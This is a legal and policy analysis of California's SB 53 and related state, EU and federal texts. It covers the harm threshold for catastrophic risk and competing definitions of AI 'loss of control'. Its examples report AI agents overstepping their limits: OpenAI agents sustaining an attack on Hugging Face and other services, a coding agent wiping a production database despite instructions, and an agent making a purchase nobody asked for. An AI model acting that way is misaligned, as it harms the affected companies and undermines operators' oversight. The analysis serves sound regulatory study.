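So far we have assumed that every case is classified correctly. Now suppose each wrong classification causes a loss of 20. In familiar cases, the rule and the standard may produce errors about equally often, which leaves the comparison unchanged. In new kinds of cases, the rule will probably do worse, because its drafters didn't foresee them, whereas someone applying a standard can look at the event itself. If the rule gets a share r of cases wrong and the standard a share s, the rule's gain per case changes from 4 to 4 − 20(r − s).

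| Rule wrong in | Standard wrong in | Cost per case, rule | Cost per case, standard | Rule cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 5 | 23rd case |
| 20% | 10% | 5 | 7 | 46th case |
| 30% | 10% | 7 | 7 | never |

A modest difference in accuracy doubles the number of cases the rule needs to break even, and a somewhat larger difference means it never does. A rule that legislators must rewrite at full cost every 20 cases also never breaks even, even if it produces no errors.

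The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to decide which kind of law California should have, but they do show what to look for. Every check counts as a use, including those that end in "no report needed". If OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times, as California alleges, and each was a separate event, then one company's testing has already produced enough uses to justify a rule in the first two rows of the table. The main remaining uncertainty is the error rate, which is likely to be high while agents keep doing things that drafters had not thought of.

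The model also gives all errors equal weight, which is wrong for reporting duties. A needless report takes up some staff time at the company and the emergency office, while a missing report may leave the state without a warning. If missed reports do much more harm than needless ones, an overinclusive rule that covers many harmless events may work better than one that tries to be exact.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A rule can therefore change what companies do before anything goes wrong. Kaplow separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule that misses important cases may only need another clause, rather than replacement with a word like "unreasonable". But extra clauses make the rule harder to apply, and California's definition of catastrophic risk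 is already complex enough for a careful guide to misstate.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and co-authors (2024) apply this kind of comparison to frontier AI. They recommend that governments start with high-level principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, while closely monitoring how developers comply and quickly building regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They favor starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and many safety practices are still immature. In terms of the table, they expect early rules to have high error rates.

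This recommendation is persuasive for duties to develop AI safely. SB 53 partly follows the same approach, since it leaves large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk. The recommendation is less persuasive for incident reports, which regulators need in order to learn which specific rules would work. If each developer interprets a broad principle for itself, regulators will learn mostly what developers choose to tell them. A plain rule that covers too much seems better suited to the early years than either a principle or a narrow rule. The recommendation also relies on regulators who can supervise closely, because otherwise companies decide for themselves what a principle means.

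### Arguments for and against a statutory definition

The simplest argument for putting a definition into law is that no company can then change it alone. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between two risk reports, as it was free to do, but it can't revise California's definition of catastrophic risk. A statutory definition is enough for a reporting duty, even though it binds only within its own statute and OpenAI keeps a much higher threshold in its voluntary policy. Legislatures also copy each other's definitions, as New York and Illinois largely did with California's. The European Union has not, and its test sets no minimum number of victims, so a company could truthfully report an event to EU regulators as a serious incident without reporting it to California as a critical safety incident.

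A fixed test also gives developers fair notice. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, a developer would have had to guess what a court would later find "unreasonable". A numerical threshold avoids that guesswork. But SB 53 also relies on "material", "control" and "deceptive", which all require judgment, so some of the vagueness has only moved to those terms.

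The unclear meaning of "loss of control" causes fewer problems than one might expect, because an incident that clearly lacks any one required element, such as injury, falls outside the definition. But as long as the absence of injury settles every case, no official or court needs to say what loss of control means, and the phrase will still be unclear when someone is hurt.

A shared test should also make reports comparable between companies and from year to year. At present, nobody can usefully compare Anthropic's four incidents with the 80 that California alleges against OpenAI. A definition of harm would only partly fix this, because the law would also have to define what counts as one incident.

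Critics of bright lines often warn that companies will aim just below them, which is easier when a company controls what the line measures. A developer cannot plan an accident so that it injures 49 people and not 51, but it does choose how much computing power to use in training, so it can stay under the line that defines a frontier model much more easily. It also chooses how closely to monitor its agents. Because California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a company that monitors poorly may have fewer deadlines to meet, and better wording of the harm threshold would not change that.

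Other laws can apply alongside a rule, however. California's suit against OpenAI alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which are much closer to standards, and a company can face such claims over an event that SB 53 does not cover. These claims come later and cost more to decide, as one would expect from Kaplow's comparison, but they give companies a reason not to treat the statutory line as the limit of their responsibility.

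Fixing the test early matters most after an incident, because everyone then has a stake in what the incident is called. If an outside body had already defined the events that companies must disclose, OpenAI could still have argued about what its agents did to the German wiki, but it would have had less say over what to call it.

Once a legislature defines a term, lawyers treat it as a technical one, but the public keeps using it in its ordinary sense. When an official says that an attack "did not meet the threshold", many listeners will take that to mean it was not serious. Legislators can't prevent this, and they have no good reason to police ordinary speech. Officials could avoid much of the confusion by giving the reason along with the result, for example by saying that the law did not require a report because nobody was injured.

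### Three questions to ask of any definition

To test whether different readers would apply a definition the same way, one could give a group of lawyers and engineers the same description of an event and count how many would report it. They should largely agree on whether "more than 50 people" is met once the facts are known. "Loss of control" would probably divide them unless the drafters specify whose control they mean, over what, and for how long. Even clear wording can be misread, as SB 53's exclusion for evaluations has been.

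Agreement on how to apply a definition is of little use if the definition misses the events it was written to cover. California's injury requirement made the Hugging Face incident easy to classify but provided no early warning, though the requirement would be sensible in a law meant only to count casualties. Which events a definition should cover depends on its purpose, and a law with two purposes, such as SB 53, may need two definitions.

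Finally, it matters who can revise the definition and how quickly, because open texture makes revision almost inevitable. OpenAI can rewrite its misalignment reporting framework at any time, which is convenient but means that the company bound by the test controls it. A legislature is slower but harder for any one company to influence. A regulator with power to adjust the details would fall between the two, provided that its changes applied only to later events and every report recorded which version of the definition its author had used.

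## The harm threshold: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, including the frameworks that large developers publish, two of the four triggers for incident reports, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and the protection of safety staff who warn of them. Developers therefore apply the definition mostly before anything has gone wrong.

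In the codified text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, the definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. To count as catastrophic, a risk must pass five tests:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage would exceed $1 billion.
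4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

### Risk and materialization

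A catastrophic risk can exist without anyone being hurt. Actual harm matters only for incident reports, where one trigger is harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.

The threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, whatever its probability. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills 5,000. The expected number of deaths is 36 for the first model and 5 for the second. Yet only the second could pose a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths are too few however likely they are. The risk must also be "material", but the statute gives no figure for this, so a one-in-a-thousand chance may or may not qualify. HB 3506, an Illinois bill, uses "non-trivial" instead, which sounds easier to meet but is no more precise. The federal FRONTIER Act bill keeps California's wording but adds a second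 step that takes probability into account. Under the U.S. House text, developers have acceptably mitigated catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both.

The word "foreseeable" causes a different problem after an accident. If nobody could have foreseen how a model came to kill 60 people, a developer might argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, so it had nothing to report under that trigger. That would be unfortunate, because the state has most to learn from failures that nobody expected. The argument is probably weak in most cases, because a developer can foresee that an autonomous cyberattack might kill people without foreseeing every step. But the text doesn't specify how detailed the foresight must be.

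"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation. The developer's activity need not be the main cause of the harm, and the word "storage" extends the test to an unreleased model on a company's servers, where someone might steal it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes a stricter test in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. If another person's act came between the developer and the harm, that version set three conditions that SB 53 lacks. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate that conduct.

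### Counting people

The definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries meet the threshold. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an incident with 45 serious injuries and $950 million in damage meets neither threshold, although most people would think it worse than one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property.

If a model gave a terrorist expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and the attack seriously injured 50 people but killed nobody, the harm would fall one victim short of the threshold, which requires more than 50.

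An attack that injures exactly 50 people falls short of the threshold, but the definition concerns the risk, and a weapon that injured 50 people could probably have injured 200. There was thus a good case for calling the risk catastrophic before the attack. It is less clear whether the risk "materialized" when the attack injured 50. On one reading it did not, because the risk was that more than 50 people would be hurt. On the other, the risk materialized when the attack took place, and any harm that followed is reportable. Most readers would probably expect the first reading. The second has some support in the wording, since the trigger covers harm "resulting from" the materialization, which suggests that the harm is separate from the materialization.

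On the first reading, a chemical attack that put 50 people in hospital might not be reportable, because the other triggers concern stolen model weights, loss of control and deception, though a cautious developer would report it anyway.

The number of victims may also change. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and a patient who seems mildly ill on the third day may be in intensive care by the twentieth. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, includes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They wanted more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline because a developer may not know all the facts by then. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report after filing it, but this helps only if the developer has filed one.

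### Counting property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". Burned buildings count, and presumably so do destroyed databases and stolen trade secrets. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A cyberattack that closed several ports for a week could cost businesses billions of dollars while destroying very little. A victim might call the lost income a loss of intangible property, and a developer would surely disagree. The definition has no general category for economic loss, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to economic damage.

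Under the California Legislature's *California § 1107.2* (2025), a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. This rule is in the Labor Code's chapter on AI whistleblowers, away from the main definition, so it is easy to miss.

Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, wipes a large logistics company's records and does $900 million of damage. As a result, the company's shares lose $5 billion in value. Only the $900 million counts toward the threshold, so the incident falls just short of it.

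There is a reasonable defense for excluding falls in share value. Shares fall partly because the company has lost property, so counting both would count some of the same loss twice. Share prices also move on rumor. Without the exclusion, shares might well count as intangible property, and an embarrassing but harmless incident could be classified as a catastrophe because traders overreacted to it. However, people who sell after the fall, or whose pensions depend on the shares, do lose money. The committee's analysis includes none of these arguments. It lists the exclusion among amendments that addressed opponents' concerns.

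The rule covers only a loss of *value*, so a model that stole $1.1 billion worth of shares would probably still cause a loss of property. It is also limited to equity. If an attack made a cryptocurrency lose $5 billion in value, the holders could still argue that their intangible property had been damaged.

### One incident or forty

SB 53 doesn't define "incident", although the threshold depends on what counts as a single incident. For example, copies of a frontier model, working without human oversight, might break into forty companies over three weeks through the same software flaw and do $30 million of damage to each. The total of $1.2 billion exceeds the threshold if the campaign is one incident, but not if each break-in is a separate incident. A partial grouping could also be enough, since 34 of the attacks come to $1.02 billion.

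The attacks could count as one incident because they share a flaw, a model and perhaps a plan, or as forty because they had different victims and dates.

The drafting history supports counting forty attacks through one flaw as forty incidents rather than one. In July 2025, the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The forty attacks would easily have qualified as a scheme or a course of conduct. By September, only "a single incident" was left. Courts often infer from such a deletion that the legislature meant to exclude what the deleted words covered. But the drafters may have thought the extra words added nothing, and the September analysis does not explain the change.

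SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), addressed this problem for attacks on critical infrastructure by covering a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks". If the forty companies had been electricity suppliers, their losses would have counted together, and the total would have been more than twice the bill's $500 million threshold.

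The single-incident limit works poorly for AI agents because a developer or user can run hundreds of copies at once against many targets. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents also got into accounts on four other services. This could count as one incident or five. Nobody has reported damage near $1 billion, so the count didn't affect whether the threshold was met. In a costlier case, the developer would be the first to decide how many incidents there were, and counting them separately would favor the developer.

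California's sentence doesn't make clear whether the single-incident limit applies to harm to people as well as property, because "arising from a single incident" comes straight after "property", with no comma. If the limit applied only to property, injuries to 51 people in separate incidents over several years might meet the threshold. The committee's September analysis applies it to both kinds of harm. This is the more sensible reading, because the same phrase also introduces the three kinds of conduct. The FRONTIER Act bill makes this reading clearer by putting a comma before "arising".

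### The listed conduct

Governor Newsom's working group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee justified the three kinds of conduct on the list by arguing that each reflects an ability that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

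The list has a gap for cyberattacks that people direct. A criminal might lead a model step by step through an attack that does $5 billion of damage. The criminal's direction is arguably meaningful human oversight, which would put the attack outside the second kind of conduct. The first kind covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July draft would have covered this attack because it included the capacity to "assist in" a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act bill would cover much of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the first kind of conduct, which does not require the model to act alone.

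SB 53's list of crimes is also short. The July draft included any serious or violent felony that a model might commit with limited human intervention. SB 1047 included even more, covering any crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The final law names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson and accidents that aren't crimes. If a model running a chemical plant killed 200 people through what looked like an honest mistake, the death toll would be four times the threshold, but the deaths would not come from a catastrophic risk as California defines it unless the model had also been evading control.

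### The exclusions

The exclusion for public information follows from the idea of marginal risk. A developer is not responsible for the risk from information that people can find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The other source can't be a foundation model, so the exclusion doesn't apply if the information is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot.

Deciding what counts as substantially similar is the hard part. For example, a model might collect the steps for making a toxin from thirty journal articles, correct two errors and put the steps in order. The finished instructions were not public, although every fact was. The committee gave this kind of synthesis as its reason for including help with weapons, so the exclusion probably should not apply. A developer could still cite the text to argue that it does. The FRONTIER Act bill mentions public availability twice,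 as an exclusion and in describing help with weapons, but it doesn't resolve the question either.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation could use a frontier model to kill thousands of people without creating a catastrophic risk under the statute. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of state and foreign governments, and it doesn't mention contractors.

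The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, though from the developer's activities rather than from the model. A developer whose model only formatted the output of somebody else's attack software could rely on this exclusion.

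### How the numbers changed

SB 53's threshold is one of several that legislators have tried in a short time.

| Text | People | Money | One incident only? | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes | No | Also covers other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No | Covers a scheme or course of conduct |
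| SB 53, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | – |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Stricter test if another person intervenes |
| RAISE Act, after amendment | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | None |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Limits developers' liability |
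| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Adds cyber weapons |

Between July and September 2025, SB 53's drafters lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and kept the $1 billion figure. This broadened the definition, while most of the other late amendments narrowed the bill. The September analysis describing the bill to committee members lists those other changes at length, but it gives no reason for lowering the number of people or for choosing $1 billion. Legislators or sponsors may have explained the figures elsewhere.

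The drafters probably chose round numbers high enough to exclude ordinary accidents, rather than calculating them. If 50 victims and $1 billion are equally serious, each victim is valued at $20 million. The July draft implies $10 million, and nothing suggests that the drafters decided over the summer to double the value of a person. The threshold would also be a poor way to value victims because it gives a broken back the same weight as a death.

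New York's original RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 people, but Governor Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the old article with one that uses California's definition, including the rule about equity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' definitions as the same. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. Because New York and Illinois adopted the figure of 50 from California, the three states' agreement isn't independent evidence that 50 is the right number.

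SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for harm above its threshold, provided the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a careless developer's model did little other damage, the victims could sue as usual if it injured 99 people, but the developer would be protected if it injured 100. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *openai backs illinois bill shielding ai firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A low threshold would help developers under SB 3444 but burdens them under SB 53, so whether a threshold is strict depends on what it is for.

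Several published accounts get these thresholds wrong. Gluck's comparison calls California's threshold "higher" than the original RAISE Act's, although 50 victims is a lower threshold than 100. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gave the Illinois property threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion. At $1 million, a fairly ordinary cyberattack might qualify. The committee's own July summary refers to 100 deaths and its September summary to 50, and both leave out serious injuries.

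Inflation will also erode the real value of the $1 billion threshold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year, but SB 53's definition has no such adjustment. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys today. The property threshold will therefore gradually become easier to reach, unlike the threshold of 50 people.

California has no routine process for correcting this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the harm figures. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act bill would let a Commerce Department official raise only the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. In New York and Illinois, by contrast, the agencies' annual reports, which start in 2028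 and 2029, are to include any recommended updates to the law, so either agency could propose new harm figures.

### Harms outside the definition

The committee's September analysis discusses many more dangers than the bill covers. It warns about political deepfakes and chatbots that persuade people more effectively than humans do, and it quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the risk that persuasive AI could "erode consensus reality". It also covers job losses, privacy violations and the danger of hospitals and banks depending on a few models with the same faults. None of these is by itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however severe it becomes. For example, a model that helped swing a national election would not meet the threshold if it injured no one and damaged no property.

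Some physical harms don't count because they build up too gradually. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice might contribute to 500 deaths over a year, one patient at a time. These deaths would fail the single-incident test, and giving bad advice isn't on the list of conduct. Fraud can also fail the single-incident test. If a model working alone tricked a million people out of $1,500 each, the total would be $1.5 billion and the conduct would be theft, but few people would describe a million separate thefts as one incident.

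SB 1047 partly addressed this problem with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A regulator could perhaps have applied it to the medical deaths. Whether it would have covered the election is more doubtful, because it is hard to say how many votes would be comparable to mass casualties.

The main argument for the narrower definition is that people can apply it. A company's staff can count victims and estimate damage, but they can't be expected to decide within 15 days whether their chatbot has harmed democracy. Two people might agree about everything the chatbot wrote and still disagree about whether it manipulated voters or informed them. Industry groups were already unhappy with the vaguer parts of SB 53. In the letter the committee quoted, they called the whistleblower test of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public inherently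 subjective and asked for a bright line. A broad definition would also let a developer write a safety framework that is mostly about misinformation and says little about weapons.

This defense is strong for political harms. Its drawback is that SB 53's frameworks need only deal with catastrophic risks, so a company can ignore its models' effect on elections and still comply in full. But a legislature that wants companies to study those effects can create a separate duty with its own term, without broadening "catastrophic" to mean anything very bad.

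The defense works less well for gradual harms. Deaths over a year can be counted as easily as deaths in a day, and so can stolen dollars. In the medical advice case, it would be hard to prove that the model materially contributed to each death, but the definition already has that problem. A limit of "more than 50 people from the same fault within twelve months" would be about as easy to apply as the present one. California's July draft came close to this with the words "course of conduct", and the committee gave no reason in its analysis for removing them.

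## Loss of control in statutes and in technical definitions

SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for harm. It gives neither a number nor a definition for loss of control, although the concept matters to both catastrophic risk and incident reports. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines twelve terms, including ordinary ones such as "property" and "deploy", but not "control". The word appears in the definition of an affiliate, where it means control of a company.

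Related phrases appear elsewhere in SB 53. The Legislature's findings list loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A catastrophic risk can involve a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the third reporting trigger is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The deception trigger concerns a model that subverts its developer's "controls or monitoring", while large developers' frameworks must cover models that circumvent "oversight mechanisms". Courts often presume that different words in a statute mean different things, but SB 53 does not explain how these phrases differ.

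The clearest difference is that a model has to do something to evade control, while people can lose control of it for any reason. Suppose a model is running a chemical plant and a technician accidentally deletes the only credentials that can stop the model. It carries on with its assigned task, and a worker is burned. The injury is probably reportable because people have lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, even though the model did not evade control.

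The phrase "developer or user" is also hard to apply, because developers and users often want different things. A model that refuses to help with a weapon, as its developer trained it to, is in a sense escaping its user's control, but legislators almost certainly did not mean to cover such refusals. The case is harder when a user tricks the model into helping, because the developer's limits have failed and the developer has lost some control, but a person is still directing the model.

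The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 use California's phrases and also leave control undefined. The three laws are uniform on this point, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state AI laws as an emerging patchwork. New York's regulator may be able to supply a definition, because the act has a section on rulemaking authority. California's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover control.

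### The European and international definitions

The EU defines loss of control in a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission released the code on July 10, 2025, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that it is voluntary. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

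This definition describes a risk that companies must assess in advance, whereas incident reporting under the AI Act depends on harm. Its "or" is ambiguous. It could mean that control is lost only when all three abilities are gone, just as most people would understand someone who has lost the ability to read or write to have lost both. On that reading, OpenAI kept control of its agents in July because it could still shut them down. The "or" could also mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, in which case OpenAI lost control for several days.

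The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, uses a much stricter definition of loss of control. Its 2025 edition described AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first half but replaces the second with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

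The change matters because the 2025 wording depends on what people know at the time, while the 2026 wording depends on what recovery actually takes, which may not be known until much later. If the only way to stop a system is to switch off every data center in a country for a week, the path to regaining control is clear but enormously costly, so the case fits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 one. If engineers spend a night with no idea how to stop a system, then find that revoking one password does it, there was no clear path during the night, even though regaining control turned out to be easy.

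Bengio and colleagues separate these scenarios from the unintended behavior of present systems. They focus on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control. Another chapter partly covers passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. In February 2026 they judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as active loss of control would require. Five months later OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for days, so that part of the assessment was soon out of date, though the agents were still far from impossible to stop.

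The definitions probably differ because they serve different purposes. The EU code is meant to get companies to think about risks in advance, so a broad category does little harm there, while a scientific review of extreme outcomes needs a narrow one. A dispute between rival groups is an unlikely explanation, since Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions of the report and one of the working groups behind the code.

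### The search for a usable definition

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked in existing research for a definition of loss of control that officials could act on, but did not find one. Their Loss of Control Playbook, from November 2025, reports that authors disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some reserve the term for systems smarter than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some also write about control and others about oversight. Oversight is weaker because a person can watch a system without being able to stop it.

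The definitions also differ on whether control must be impossible to recover. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report, describes an AI system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The think tank RAND requires only that oversight fail to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The broadest definition that Stix and colleagues quote comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It lists seven alternatives, including behavior contrary to instructions, operation beyond the intended scope, and subversion of shutdown mechanisms. Only the seventh, unpredictable behavior, mentions harm to humanity, and the grammar suggests the other six don't require it. If so, a chatbot that answers in French when its operator has specified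 English would meet the definition of loss of control.

Definitions of loss of control from established industries were of little help. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft strays from its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source.

Stix and colleagues then compared the EU code with the 2025 Safety Report, because both came out of wide consultation. They found that even these two definitions differ on whether loss of control has already happened. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers this because nobody was reliably directing the agent, but the 2025 Report's wording doesn't because people regained control easily. In practice, officials could either raise the alarm over small mishaps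 until nobody listens or miss the early signs of something serious.

### The Playbook's three degrees

Stix and colleagues studied the scenarios people describe when they write about loss of control, rather than proposing another one-line definition. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the rest included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

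They ranked the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has set going. This gave three degrees:

1. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The database case belongs here, and so does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
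2. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment is possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
3. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in the four extinction scenarios.

Stix and colleagues describe degrees of loss of control, but they don't count Deviation as loss of control. They separate it from the Bounded kind at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They took this threshold from a 2011 assessment by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. The result is close to California's threshold for property damage.

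The distinction between severity and persistence is the most useful part of the scheme, but Stix and colleagues lost it in their estimates because they used economic damage as a proxy for both and used the same estimate twice for each scenario. An AI system that destroys a hospital's records in one minute and then stops is severe but not persistent, and a harmless program that nobody can remove from the internet is the reverse. With only a single dollar figure, readers can't distinguish these cases from ones that are moderately bad in both respects.

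The literature also supports the $1.4 billion threshold less firmly than it appears to. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, roughly 21 times as much, so a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would fit the literature equally well. The absence of small scenarios is weak evidence about what the term means, because people who write about the future of AI tend to describe disasters and seldom write detailed narratives about short episodes that hurt nobody.

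A better argument for excluding small events is that the EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and an unwanted purchase does not. But this argument does not justify reading "loss of control" narrowly in California, where the third trigger requires only a single injury, not a large economic effect. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are inexact and that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse events.

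*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies only extreme cases of loss of control. Starting from the 2026 Safety Report, it separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. It divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones, where people have become too dependent on AI or many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. It then sets out three classes of response, ranging from isolating particular systems to shutting down a country's power supply.

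Distinguishing adversarial from accidental cases helps in an emergency, because an automatic cutoff may end an accident but only delay an adversary. Whether recovery is costly or impossible would make a poor legal test, because the main way to find out that it is impossible is to try repeatedly and fail.

### Control as a loop

Safety engineers ask which part of a control system failed, rather than how bad the event was. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat is the controller, switching on the heating is its control action, the thermometer gives it feedback, and the room's temperature is the controlled process. If the thermometer sticks at a low reading, the room overheats even though the heating responds correctly to every command.

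Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STAMP and STPA to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. STAMP is a theory of accidents that treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, called safety constraints, and STPA is its accompanying method of hazard analysis. On this view, people have lost control of a system they are supposed to control whenever it operates outside its safety constraints.

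A control action, such as an order to stop an AI agent, can be unsafe in four ways. Engineers may fail to give the order when they should, or give it when they shouldn't, for example while the agent is halfway through repairing a power station. They may give it too late. Or they may apply it for the wrong length of time, for example by restoring network access before every copy of the agent has stopped. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be a particular problem, because AI systems can act much faster than the people supervising them.

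The breach of Hugging Face can be described as a control loop, in which operators receive feedback about a system and use it to decide whether to intervene. In June, staff received an alert but saw no need to stop the run. In July, the feedback came eight days after the main attack had begun. Nothing in the public record suggests that an order to stop would have failed. OpenAI had a working off switch, but staff did not see a reason to use it in time. This description is more useful than simply saying that OpenAI did or didn't lose control.

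Barrett and colleagues analyze a simple arrangement with human controllers and leave out interactions among agents, although the agents' messages to one another were central to the attack. A more basic problem for the law is who sets the constraints. If developers write their own, the company with the fewest rules will have the fewest incidents classified as loss of control.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add a time limit to the definition of loss of control. They study AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them, and say that people have lost control in this setting when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in the time available to prevent serious harm. An off switch that takes a day to work is therefore fast enough for a process that would take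 a week to cause such harm, but too slow for one that would take an hour.

Carlucci and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical company built from public sources, including real developers' published frameworks. The published material described access controls and monitoring in some detail. It named someone who could expand a system's use, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a system and nobody responsible for incident reports. The researchers caution that companies may have such people without saying so, but an outsider still can't tell whether the loop is complete. They conclude that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

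### Five points of difference

| Definition | How severe | How long | How reversible | Must the model act against instructions? | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, "loss of control" trigger | Death or bodily injury | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| State laws, "evading the control" | Risk of more than 50 victims or over $1 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Probably | Developer or user |
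| EU code | Large enough to be a systemic risk | Not stated | Can be reversible | No | Humans in general |
| Safety Report, 2025 | Not stated | Lasting, by implication | No clear path back | No | Anyone's |
| Safety Report, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | Not stated | Lasting, by implication | Extremely costly or impossible | No, but it must undermine control | Anyone's |
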